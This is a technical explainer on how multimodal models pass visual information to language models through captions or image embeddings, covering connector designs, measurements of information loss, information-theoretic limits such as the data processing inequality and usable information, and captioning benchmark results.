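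Those 158,000 examples, which taught LLaVA how to answer questions about pictures, also came from a kind of caption pipeline. Liu and colleagues had text-only GPT models write them from human captions and lists of object positions in the COCO dataset, so the questions could cover only what the captions and lists contained. For LLaVA-1.5, they added several datasets of questions that people had written about images, including some about printed text.

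The highest-resolution version of CLIP accepts images of 336 by 336 pixels. A variant called LLaVA-1.5-HD avoids part of the resizing loss by cutting a larger image into tiles, encoding each one separately, and adding a shrunken copy of the whole image for context. With the 13-billion-parameter language model, this method raised accuracy from 53.6% to 57.5% on VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from visually impaired people.

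### How many vectors an image gets

Earlier systems used far fewer embeddings per image. Frozen, which scored far below PICa on OK-VQA, used just two. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) trained its image encoder on captions by backpropagating through a language model whose parameters stayed fixed. With no solved examples in the prompt, Frozen scored 29.5% on VQAv2. A version trained on blacked-out images scored 26.2%, so the image added only about three points.

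Two embeddings could carry more than that, though. When Tsimpoukelli and colleagues added VQAv2 questions to the training data, Frozen scored 48.4% and the blacked-out version 39.1%. The picture now added about nine points through the same two embeddings, which suggests that training on captions alone had partly limited the earlier result.

*Flamingo* (2022) introduced a resampler, a small network that condenses any number of image features into 64 vectors. Each vector starts as a learned query and gathers information from the whole image. The language model reads these vectors through extra attention layers. LLaVA and PaLM-E, a model for controlling robots, instead place image embeddings among the word embeddings.

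In *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), the connector reduces CLIP's 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers to 32 vectors of 768, which is less than a tenth as many numbers. The paper calls this an "information bottleneck" that removes "irrelevant visual information". The connector's queries learned what to extract by training on pairs of images and text, so "irrelevant" here means irrelevant to captions. The queries are also the same for every image and question. If no training caption mentioned the coffee level, the connector could discard it for the same reason as a captioner that doesn't see the question.

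### Three connectors, and what each can discard

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, compared the connectors of three later models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Model | Connector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Two-layer network | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 |
| Idefics2 | Resampler | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Merger | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 |

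LLaVA's two-layer network processes each patch separately, so it can't skip a patch or blend two together. It could still map two different embeddings to the same output, but it has plenty of room to avoid that. In the original one-layer version, it would lose nothing at all as long as the columns of $W$ are linearly independent, because the encoder's output would follow exactly from the connector's:

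$$Z_v = (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top H_v$$

A random matrix of this shape almost always meets that condition, and a trained one probably does too. LLaVA-1.5 adds a nonlinear step, so the simple guarantee no longer holds, but the output is still four times as wide as the input.

The resampler in Idefics2 compresses an average of nine patches into each vector. It can lose an object's exact position, the number of similar objects in a group, or small details that its learned queries miss. If one of 12 mugs on a shelf is full, the 64 vectors may record a shelf of mugs but little about the full one.

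Qwen2.5-VL's merger joins the embeddings of four neighbouring patches into a list of 5,120 numbers and reduces it to 3,584. This preserves the rough layout, since each output corresponds to a known square of the image, but it may lose differences inside the square, such as a thin line of coffee just below the rim. How much the merger discards depends on how much information the four embeddings share, and neighbouring patches often look alike.

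### Measuring the change at the connector

Li and colleagues measured the connectors' effect in two ways, using six main datasets that cover question answering, captioning and image retrieval. For the first measurement, they averaged each image's patch embeddings into one vector and listed the images with the most similar vectors, both before and after the connector. The overlap between the two lists is

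$$R(x,k) = \frac{|N_{\text{before}}(x,k) \cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)|}{k}$$

where $N(x,k)$ is the set of the $k$ images nearest to image $x$. LLaVA and Idefics2 kept roughly half of their neighbours, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 40–60% divergence. Qwen2.5-VL lost nearly 90%.

For the second measurement, they trained a separate network for each model to reconstruct the encoder's patch embeddings from the connector's output, and recorded the squared error. They also tested how well the averaged vectors could find photographs of the same species in a set of bird pictures:

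| Model | Neighbours kept (birds) | Retrieval before | Retrieval after | Reconstruction error (COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40% | 21.8% | 17.2% | 0.087 |
| Idefics2 | 39% | 30.8% | 25.3% | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 11.7% | 26.4% | 1.069 |

A retrieval succeeds when the five nearest pictures include the right species. LLaVA and Idefics2 each lost about a fifth of their successes. The paper's text reports a 41.4% drop for LLaVA, but that figure matches a stricter measure in the appendix, based on only the nearest picture. Qwen2.5-VL's neighbours changed the most, yet its retrieval success rate more than doubled.

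That result is hard to square with treating changed neighbours as lost information, because a connector can change an image's neighbours without losing anything. Suppose images A, B and C have the embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The nearest neighbour of A is B. A connector that multiplies the first number by five moves B to (5, 0), and the nearest neighbour of A becomes C. A's overlap for $k = 1$ drops to zero, but dividing the first number by five recovers every embedding exactly. A connector can also lose information without changing any neighbours. If one small number in the embedding records the coffee level, a connector could delete it and leave every image's neighbours the same.

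Li and colleagues concede in a footnote that their "information loss" may be a discrepancy between representations and not a true loss. Their reconstruction results for LLaVA support this reading. They normalised the embeddings, so a network that always output the average would have an error of about 1. The reconstruction network's error of 0.087 means it recovered roughly 90% of the variation in the encoder's output, even though about half of the neighbours had changed. LLaVA's connector seems to rearrange far more information than it removes, although a detail such as the coffee level could be in the part the network failed to recover.

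The higher errors for the other two models are harder to interpret. A low error proves that the information is still there, but a high one may only mean that the reconstruction network did a poor job, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The error depends heavily on the type of network. On LLaVA's embeddings, a three-layer network had an error of about 0.05, while a larger transformer, the type they used for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL, had an error of about 0.23. Qwen2.5-VL's average error was 1.069 on all five datasets for which they report it. This is slightly worse than always outputting the average embedding, so the network probably learned nothing useful about this model.

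Images with higher reconstruction error tend to get worse captions from LLaVA and Idefics2, but the link is weak. When Li and colleagues ranked COCO images by this error, LLaVA's captions scored 74.0 on CIDEr for the quarter with the highest error and 87.0 for the quarter with the lowest. Idefics2's captions scored 40.8 and 66.1. Across individual images, the correlation between error and CIDEr score was only −0.08 for LLaVA and −0.21 for Idefics2, and there was none for Qwen2.5-VL.

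VizWiz allows a more specific test because it marks which part of each image contains the answer. LLaVA was less accurate when reconstruction error was high in the patches containing the answer, but not when it was high elsewhere. In one example, someone asked for the fifth number in a picture. LLaVA answered "18", and the patches covering the correct digit, an 8, were among the ten with the highest error. This is consistent with the connector losing the digit, but small or blurred lettering might also be hard both to reconstruct and to read, in which case the connector wouldn't have caused the mistake.

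### Losses before the connector

All of these measurements start from the encoder's output, so they can't detect anything the encoder has already dropped. By the data processing inequality, the connector can't restore that information, although the language model may still guess it correctly.

The encoder's training strongly affects what reaches the connector. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) attaches many encoders to the same few language models. Versions of I-JEPA and DINOv2, which learn from images without captions, were among the weaker encoders. Multimodal models built on them scored about 8% on questions about documents and 9–10% on questions about text in photographs. The same models scored 72–83% on POPE, a yes-or-no test of whether an object is in the picture. Their embeddings apparently retained a fair amount of information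 about which objects were present but almost none about the content of any written text.

Training without captions is probably only part of the explanation. A small version of MetaCLIP 2, which did train on captions, scored 21% on text in photographs but 9.6% on documents. It took images only 224 pixels wide, and a page of print is illegible at that size.

The 576 embeddings also repeat one another. *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026) found that the average similarity between embeddings after the connector was 0.38 for image embeddings and 0.04 for word embeddings, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The paper attributes this to the encoder's layers, which repeatedly mix information between patches while training rewards a good summary of the whole image.

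*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 60% of the image embeddings in the models it studied carry image-specific information. The rest are nearly the same for every picture, and removing them doesn't lower scores. When Fan and colleagues fitted an object or a piece of text into a single patch, that patch's embedding often contained the object's identity, colour and shape, or the lettering, before the language model had processed it.

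### Does a model need a separate encoder?

One possible remedy for how much pretrained encoders discard is to train the encoder together with the language model, so that errors in the model's output can change what the encoder keeps. Another is to remove the encoder and feed patches of pixels straight into the language model. Kimi K3's encoder was trained from scratch alongside the language model, while Google's Gemma 4 has no encoder. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling without one, then put a 292-million-parameter encoder into Inkling 2 Small.

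Comparing these models wouldn't settle the question, because they also differ in size, data and computing budget. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own models, including the language model, from scratch on the same data. They matched total training computation, so pretraining an encoder left less computation for the rest of training.

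Pretraining the encoder didn't help. With a language model of 1.7 billion parameters, four kinds of pretrained encoder did about as well as one trained from scratch when pretraining took up to 15% of the budget, but scores fell clearly when it took 60%. Brown and colleagues then stopped counting pretraining towards the budget. More of it raised the encoder's accuracy at recognising the main subject of a picture from 80.4% to 84.4%, but accuracy on visual questions was highest after the shortest pretraining. An encoder can evidently improve at its training task without passing on more of the information needed to answer visual questions.

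Removing the encoder did hurt. These are percentages of correct answers for the 1.7-billion-parameter models, with "vision-only layers" meaning extra parameters that process image positions and ignore words:

| Design | Visual questions | Of which text and charts | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained from scratch | 44.4 | 38.2 | 49.7 |
| No encoder | 39.0 | 25.2 | 50.7 |
| No encoder, larger language model | 38.8 | 25.1 | 51.4 |
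| Vision-only layers, first eight | 45.0 | 36.0 | 50.4 |
| Vision-only layers, last eight | 35.1 | 23.3 | 49.8 |

The model in the third row has as many extra parameters as the encoder (0.4 billion), but they process words as well as images, and it still performs worse than the model with the encoder. The model in the fourth row has the same number reserved for images in its earliest layers, and it matches the encoder. So the model needs some capacity reserved for vision early on, but that capacity doesn't have to be in a separate encoder. Across five sizes of language model, the design without an encoder needed about three times as much computation to match the design with one.

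These results suggest that the representation that loses the least information isn't always the best. The model without an encoder gets nearly all the pixel values of the resized image, because 588 values fit easily into one of its embeddings, while an encoder probably discards some of them. Yet the model with the encoder scored 13 points higher on text and charts, where fine detail matters most. The pixels of a letter are of little use if the network hasn't learned to turn them into a form that later layers can recognise as a letter.

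Training affects which visual details the embeddings carry. Brown and colleagues' models, like LLaVA, get their training signal only from predicting text. Most of the text about images used to train Brown and colleagues' models consisted of captions written by Qwen2.5-VL-32B. This training gives no signal to preserve a visual detail that never helps predict a caption or an answer, whether or not the encoder was pretrained separately.

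Some of this may not transfer to the largest models. Brown and colleagues' language models had at most 6.4 billion parameters, and most training used images 224 pixels wide. They also pretrained their encoders on the same images as the rest of the model, so an encoder trained on much more data might still help. But when they started from a language model already trained on text, as many developers do, the pretrained encoder still did worse than the one trained from scratch, mostly on text, charts and questions that require close looking.

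### Can image embeddings be read as words?

Image embeddings would be easier to inspect if people could translate them into words. The simplest method is to compare an embedding with the entries in the language model's vocabulary table. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *LATENTLENS* that this is the wrong comparison because a vocabulary entry has no context.

One method runs about three million short image descriptions through the language model and stores each word's embedding at several layers. It then finds the words whose stored embeddings are most similar to a given image embedding. For an image patch showing part of a tall building, the closest match was "stories" in a phrase about a building with many stories.

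GPT-5 judged whether any of the five best matches described something in or near the patch, something elsewhere in the image, or a related concept. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers tested, 68% of image embeddings had at least one such match. The share was 32% when the embeddings were compared with the vocabulary table, and 24% with an older method based on the model's output layer. GPT-5's judgments agreed substantially with people's on 1,020 cases.

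Among models that other developers had released, the rate was 86% for Molmo-7B-D, between 55% and 62% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and 33–35% for two larger models. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced the biggest drops to a few stored words that were the closest match for most image embeddings, whatever the image showed. Correcting for this raised the rate to roughly 50–80% at every layer in the three models they rechecked.

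Image embeddings also tend to resemble words partway through the language model more than words at its input. Even before the image embeddings entered the first layer, their closest matches were mostly word representations from around layers 8 to 16, which already reflect the surrounding sentence. This may help explain why a connector as small as LLaVA's works, since its outputs don't have to match individual vocabulary entries.

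A readable embedding may contain more than the word it resembles. One that matches "clocks" might also contain the time on the clock face, but a list of nearest words can't show whether it does. The words also come from a collection of captions, so the method is unlikely to return "nearly overflowing" for the mug if hardly any captions in the collection use that phrase. Krojer and colleagues didn't study whether the words they found affect a model's answers.

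The encoder's effect is clearest with printed text. When an image contained the word "couch", Krojer and colleagues found that the closest match for the patch containing the word was "couch" if the encoder was CLIP. With DINOv2, which was trained without captions, they found generic words such as "screenshot".

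## Why can a caption never add information about an image, yet still be enough?

A captioner and a vision encoder both compute their output from a photograph, so neither can add information about the scene that the photograph lacks. Their output can still keep everything a particular task needs and be easier for a language model to use. Information theory makes both ideas exact, and decision theory shows how much worse decisions become when a detail is missing.

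### The data processing inequality

Suppose the mug on the kitchen counter is equally likely to be red, blue, green or white and, whatever its colour, equally likely to be full or empty. A clear photograph shows which of the eight equally likely combinations is true, so it resolves log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The caption "a red mug on a counter" narrows the eight combinations to two, so it carries 2 bits and leaves 1 bit unresolved.

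Mutual information extends this count to outcomes that aren't equally likely and to signals that are sometimes wrong. For an image $X$ and a task variable $Y$, which is whatever the right answer depends on, it is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ before seeing the image, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty after seeing it. If $Y$ is whether the mug is full, the photograph carries 1 bit about $Y$, but the caption carries none because half of all red mugs are full.

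The task variable, the image and the caption $C$ form what mathematicians call a Markov chain, $Y \to X \to C$. The coffee affects the photograph and the photograph affects the caption, but the coffee has no other influence on the caption. For any such chain,

$$I(C;Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

This is the data processing inequality. The proof counts the information in the image and the caption together in two ways:

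$$I(X;Y) + I(C;Y \mid X) = I(C;Y) + I(X;Y \mid C)$$

The second term on the left is zero, because the caption adds nothing about the coffee for someone who already has the photograph. The last term on the right, which can't be negative, is therefore exactly what the caption loses. It is the information about the coffee that someone who has read the caption could still get from the photograph.

The same limit applies to embeddings. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023) uses this Markov chain for any representation that a network computes from its input, so $C$ could also stand for the 576 embeddings that LLaVA's language model receives.

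The inequality holds only if the captioner receives nothing about the scene except the image. A captioner that also had the previous video frame, or a reading from a scale under the mug, could correctly report that the mug is full when the photograph doesn't show it. Giving the captioner the question $Q$ doesn't break the inequality, because the reader has the question too, and $I(C;Y \mid Q)$ still can't exceed $I(X;Y \mid Q)$.

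A caption can also draw on background knowledge. The captioner might recognise the mug's design from its training and write that the mug holds 350 millilitres. The probabilities in the formula already include every regularity that links pictures to facts, so the inequality describes an ideal reader who knows all of them and could have inferred the volume from the photograph. A real reader may not know the design, and would then learn the volume from the caption but not from the photograph alone.

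Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MIRL*, apply the inequality to a multimodal model that describes an image before reasoning about it. They scored each description by how much the image reduced the model's uncertainty about each next token, then grouped responses by score. On MathVista, accuracy rose from about 32% in the lowest group to 80% in the highest, and the correlation between score and accuracy was between 0.71 and 0.94 on six benchmarks. Grouping averages out a lot of variation, so the score is probably a much weaker predictor of whether a single description will succeed. Zhang and colleagues also call their use of the inequality an analogy, which is right, because their model still has the image while it reasons and can recover a detail missing from the description, whereas the text-only model in a caption pipeline can't.

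### When a caption loses nothing

A caption loses no information relevant to a task when $I(C;Y) = I(X;Y)$. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Once a reader has the caption, the rest of the image doesn't change the probability of any answer, so an ideal reader decides equally well with or without the image. For the question about milk, "a red mug filled to the brim" is sufficient.

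The complete image is always sufficient too, so a sufficient representation need not be compressed. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei (2019), in *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning*, therefore turn to the minimal sufficient statistic, which keeps all the information about $Y$ and as little else as possible. For the milk question, this statistic is a single word, "full" or "empty".

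Whether a caption is enough depends on the task. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) gives the example of a speech recording and its transcript. The transcript contains orders of magnitude less information than the sound wave but preserves all the information about the words. It loses most of the information needed to identify the speaker.

A caption written before the question is known must contain enough information to answer every question that might follow. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) studies a simple version of this problem. One language model holds a table of $K$ yes-or-no entries, and another needs one of them. If the first model must send its message before receiving a request, a reliable message needs on the order of $K$ bits. If the second model sends a request first, the request takes $\lceil \log_2 K \rceil$ bits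 and the answer takes one. For a table of 1,024 entries, that is 11 bits instead of roughly 1,000.

Chu and Shen tested this with Qwen3.5-27B, allowing 64 tokens for messages. The model answered all 100 test cases correctly when it could send a question first, and 74 when it received as many table entries as fit, without sending a question. The advantage of sending a question disappeared for tables of up to 64 entries when a program encoded the whole table compactly enough to fit in the same 64 tokens. A captioner can't easily do the same, because a photograph doesn't come with an agreed list of facts in a fixed order.

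Even a captioner that knows the question can write an insufficient caption. In another of Chu and Shen's examples, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the customer received. If each reports only how likely the two are to match, both correctly say 50%, and combining their reports doesn't help. Naming the connectors would show whether they match. On a larger task of this kind, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while passing on the underlying facts gave 60. Similarly, if the question is whether a lid fits a mug and only the reader has the mug's measurements, the captioner should describe the lid instead of giving a verdict.

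### Trading length against relevance

Full sufficiency may take more words than a developer can afford. The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues introduced, turns this into a trade-off. Applied to captions, it looks for the way of writing them that minimises

$$I(C;X) - \beta\, I(C;Y)$$

The first term measures all the information the caption retains about the image, and the second rewards the information relevant to the task. The weight $\beta$ sets how many bits of description one relevant bit is worth.

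Suppose $Y$ is whether the mug is full, and lower scores are better. An empty caption scores 0. Naming only the colour scores 2, because it uses two bits on something irrelevant to $Y$. Reporting only whether the mug is full scores $1 - \beta$, and reporting both facts scores $3 - \beta$. The best caption therefore reports only whether the mug is full when $\beta$ is above 1, and is empty when $\beta$ is below 1.

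In *What Makes for Good Image Captions?*, Chen, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) adapt this trade-off to captioning and add a term that keeps the text readable for people. They point out that a lossless caption would be extremely long because it would have to include all the irrelevant low-level detail. They also had a text-only model answer 5,000 VQAv2 questions using captions from several systems. It answered fewer questions correctly with detailed captions from the small model MobileVLM-v2 than with single-sentence captions from InternVL, so a longer caption isn't necessarily closer to sufficient.

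Everyday vocabulary reflects this kind of trade-off. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) analysed the words that speakers of 110 languages and of American English used for 330 colour samples. In every language, the colour words came close to the best possible accuracy for their complexity. "Red" is therefore an efficient word for telling someone roughly what colour a mug is, but a poor description for a potter who has to match the glaze, because colour words are efficient for general communication and not for that task.

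### What a missing bit costs

Mutual information measures how much a caption leaves out, but not how much the omission matters, which depends on how the caption will be used.

Suppose a robot has to carry the mug to a table. Carrying it fast has a penalty of 10 if the mug is full, because the coffee spills, and 0 if it is empty. Carrying it carefully always has a penalty of 1 for the extra time. If the robot sees the mug clearly, it carries full mugs carefully and empty ones fast, for an expected penalty of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If it has only the caption "a red mug on a counter", going fast has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the robot does better to be careful every time, for a penalty of 1. Having the missing bit would reduce the expected penalty by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

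Decision theorists call this difference the value of information. For actions $a$ and a signal $C$, it is

$$\min_a \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(a,Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_C\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(a,Y) \mid C\big]\Big]$$

The first part is the cost of the best choice without the signal, and the second is the average cost when the robot can adapt its choice to what the signal says. The same calculation works for other captions:

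| What the robot receives | Bits about the mug | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Colour only | 2 | 1 |
| Full or empty, always correct | 1 | 0.5 |
| Full or empty, correct 99% of the time | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Full or empty, correct 90% of the time | 0.53 | 1 |
| Clear photograph | 3 | 0.5 |

The colour caption has twice as many bits as a correct report about the coffee, but it is worth nothing here. A report that is right 90% of the time is also worth nothing, because when the report is "empty" there is still a 10% chance of a spill, which has a penalty of 10, so going fast has no benefit on average. A caption can therefore be informative and usually right without improving any decision.

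The value also depends on how common full mugs are. If only one mug in ten is full, knowing whether a mug is full provides just 0.47 bits of information, but it lowers the robot's average penalty by 0.9, from 1 to 0.1 per mug. Without that knowledge, the robot would incur the penalty of 1 for every mug. With a clear view, it incurs the penalty only for the one in ten that needs care.

Equally short and accurate reports can also leave different amounts of work for later. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) describes a service centre that can handle eleven of its twelve appointments and needs one outside provider for the last. A one-bit report can indicate whether a particular provider is available, which sometimes completes the plan at once. Another can indicate whether any provider in a record is available. A "yes" to this doesn't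 identify the provider, but it shows that reading the record will solve the problem. Which report is better depends on whether the planner can go back to the records and how much effort that takes. Likewise, the caption "A mug, contents not clear from this angle" is more useful to a reader that can request another look than to one that has to act immediately.

### When one observation is better for every task

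A caption's value depends on the task, but some observations are at least as good as others for every task. In the early 1950s, the mathematician David Blackwell worked out when this happens. A garbling of an observation is anything someone could produce from it, possibly with some randomness, without further access to the scene. By Blackwell's theorem, one observation is at least as good as another for every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbling of the first.

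*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives the short argument for one direction. Anyone with the better observation can garble it themselves and then follow whatever rule they would have used with the garbled version. The other direction is much harder to prove.

A caption is a garbling of its image, because the captioner is the kind of process the definition describes. So an ideal decision maker would never do better with the caption than with the image on any task.

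A caption is a garbling of the image embeddings if the captioner writes from the same embeddings that a multimodal model would receive. But the captioner usually has its own encoder, in which case neither signal has to be a garbling of the other. The captioner might process the photograph at full size and mention a coffee line that disappears when LLaVA shrinks the picture. LLaVA's embeddings might encode how close the mug is to the edge of the counter, which the captioner left out. Even an ideal reader would then prefer the caption for some tasks and the embeddings for others.

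Counting bits can't settle such cases. In an example from Rauh and colleagues, an agent has to respond to one of three states, and in one of them it earns nothing whatever it does. Based on the probabilities they give, one signal carries about 0.66 bits about the state and the other about 0.31 bits, but the agent earns an average of 0.375 with the more informative signal and 0.5 with the less informative one. Much of the extra information only helps the agent recognise the state in which its choice doesn't matter.

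### Five thousand bits against 38 million

People often argue for embeddings on the grounds that they can hold more information than captions. A 300-token caption from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold up to 300 × log₂ 100,000, or about 5,000 bits. LLaVA's 576 embeddings have 4,096 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, a common format, they can hold about 38 million bits, more than 7,000 times as many.

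Both figures are upper limits, far above what the signals actually contain. Most sequences of 300 tokens are nonsense that no captioner would write. *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision* (Gong and Gong, 2026) puts the content of a thirty-word caption at about 100 nats, or 144 bits. The nominal capacity of such a caption, at around 40 tokens, would be over 600 bits.

By the data processing inequality, the embeddings can't contain more information about LLaVA's resized photograph than the photograph itself does. The photograph consists of 338,688 colour values of 8 bits each, or 2.7 million bits, so at least nine-tenths of the embeddings' capacity can't hold information about it. Neighbouring pixels are also easy to predict from one another, which lowers the limit below 2.7 million bits. Gong and Gong's image code reconstructs a picture 256 pixels wide, with some loss, from about 2,500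 nats, or 3,600 bits.

Training determines which information a code of limited length keeps. Gong and Gong prove that a code can be the best possible for reproducing pixels at every length and still have nothing relevant to the caption in its first half. Their construction has two independent quantities, one of which varies much more than the other. Suppose the lighting in a set of kitchen photographs has 100 times the variance of the coffee level. The first ½ ln 100 ≈ 2.3 nats of a code that minimises squared error then describe only the lighting. If the caption mentions only the coffee, a code no longer than that is useless for predicting the caption.

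Their measurements on real images are less extreme. With a quarter of the code, a version they trained for pixel accuracy carried 0.68 nats of caption information per caption token. A version they trained to put language first carried 1.97 nats, but reproduced the image less faithfully at that length.

Capacity is a poor guide to usefulness. *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making* (2019) notes that comparing capacities doesn't fit a framework in which people choose between signals by expected utility. The robot needs one bit, and a caption and a set of embeddings can each carry far more than that.

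Gong and Gong's code for an entire picture takes about 3,600 bits, so a captioner could in principle write it out in around 220 tokens. This "caption" would determine the picture to within the code's accuracy, but it would look like gibberish, and a language model would be unlikely to get any information about the picture from it.

### Usable information

Mutual information does not depend on how hard a signal is to interpret. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an encrypted message. The message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, because anyone with unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it is useless to someone who can't break the encryption.

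Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules, which are the ones a particular reader is able to use. The uncertainty that remains after the reader receives $X$ is the lowest average error that any rule in the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that rule $f$ gives to the correct answer. Usable information is the improvement over having no signal at all:

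$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If the family includes every possible rule, usable information is ordinary mutual information and the data processing inequality applies. With a smaller family, processing a signal can increase its usable information.

For example, suppose an encoder records the coffee level in a mug as two independent numbers, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the mug is full when they match. Together, the numbers determine whether the mug is full, so their mutual information with the answer is 1 bit. A reader that can use only one of the numbers gets zero usable information, because the chance of a full mug is still one half whichever number it uses. A captioner that compares the numbers and writes "full" or "empty" raises the usable information to 1 bit. The caption is shorter than the original signal and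 adds nothing new about the mug, but the captioner has done a calculation that the reader couldn't do.

This is why a model can answer more accurately from text than from the image, as GPT-4o did on MathVista in Huang and colleagues' tests, without contradicting the inequality. The image has at least as much information as the text, but the model may be unable to extract as much from it. The same distinction explains why Brown and colleagues' models did worse on text and charts without a vision encoder, and why Li and colleagues' reconstruction errors depended on the type of network. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the concept of usable information to compare both which information networks encode and how they encode it.

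*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) makes the same point about training data. AlphaZero learned to play board games at a superhuman level from little more than their rules. In the classical sense, the rules already contained everything it learned, but no player could have used that information without an enormous amount of computation. Finzi and colleagues conclude that any useful measure of information must account for the observer's computing limits.

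Extra computation by the language model can also close the gap. Chu and Shen sent Qwen3.5-27B a complete, compactly coded table of 1,024 entries, and it found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. With the same message and eight times as much room for reasoning, it found the right entry in all 25. Three errors are a small sample, but missing information can't have caused them.

How much information is usable depends on the model reading it, so a result for one language model may not hold for another. The definition also assumes the best rule in the family, which a real model may not have learned. A model's performance can therefore set a lower bound on how useful a signal is, but poor performance doesn't show that the information is unusable.

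Ao and colleagues separate the two sources of failure directly. They write a planner's risk as the lowest risk that anyone could achieve with the available information, plus an excess that comes from using it badly. The same split works for the robot's costs:

| What the robot receives | Lowest possible cost | Excess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings from which it can't extract the coffee level | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
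| "A red mug on a counter" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "A red mug filled to the brim", or "an empty red mug" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Replacing an image with a caption can never lower the minimum possible loss, but it can reduce the excess above that minimum. The caption works better than the image when it reduces the excess by more than it raises the minimum. The top two rows have the same total loss but need different remedies. A robot that can't use its embeddings needs better training or more computation. A robot that knows only the mug's colour has made the best choice it can, and more reasoning won't help until it gets another look at the mug.

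## How much usable information is lost when a model's caption replaces the image?

Researchers measure the loss by having a multimodal model caption an image and a text-only model answer questions about the image from the caption alone. They then compare its accuracy with that of answers based on the image itself. In the largest test of this kind, accuracy was 9 to 32 percentage points lower with captions, depending on which model wrote them. Some of that gap comes from the design of the test, but much of it seems to come from details that the captioning model could detect but left out.

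### Fifty questions for every image

For *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 657 images: 158 everyday photographs, 178 documents, 121 shopping pages and 200 scenes for embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in physical space). For each kind of image, they listed the information an application might need, such as what an object is made of, whether a table has column headings, or whether a robot could grasp a handle. Three OpenAI models then wrote multiple-choice questions about the items on each list.

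The finished benchmark has 33,027 questions, or about 50 per image, while most benchmarks have one to three per image. A caption that covers only the obvious facts therefore can't score well.

The reader is Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model from Alibaba. Before the test, it tried each question ten times without the image or a caption, and Yang and colleagues removed the questions it got right clearly more often than chance. This precaution is sensible because PICa's lucky guesses about wall colours had counted as correct answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered the remaining questions from the images. Questions for which both models chose the intended answer went straight into the benchmark, and people reviewed the rest. In samples of 50 questions per kind of image, this review raised the share of sound questions from 86–88% to 95–100%.

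Except on yes-or-no questions, the reader can also choose "Cannot answer from the caption". With $K$ ordinary options, the score for a question is

$$s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \\ \frac{1}{K} + 0.05 & \text{if the reader declines} \end{cases}$$

Most questions have four options, so declining earns 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 expected from random guessing. The rule penalises a misleading caption more than an incomplete one. A blank caption would score about 30, so a caption that scores 47 is only about 17 points better than no caption. The comparison between captions and images uses plain accuracy instead, which counts declining as wrong.

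### From 9 to 32 points

The table gives the results for captions written in response to "Describe this image in detail". The first three numeric columns are averages over the four kinds of image, and the last four show the gap for each kind. All values are in percentage points.

| Captioner | From image | From caption | Gap | Everyday | Documents | Shopping | Embodied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
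| GPT-5 | 97.9 | 88.7 | 9.2 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.7 | 87.0 | 10.7 | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 95.7 | 84.7 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 94.8 | 80.7 | 14.1 | 17.1 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 24.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0 | 73.6 | 16.4 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 95.3 | 74.6 | 20.7 | 22.4 | 18.5 | 14.5 | 27.5 |
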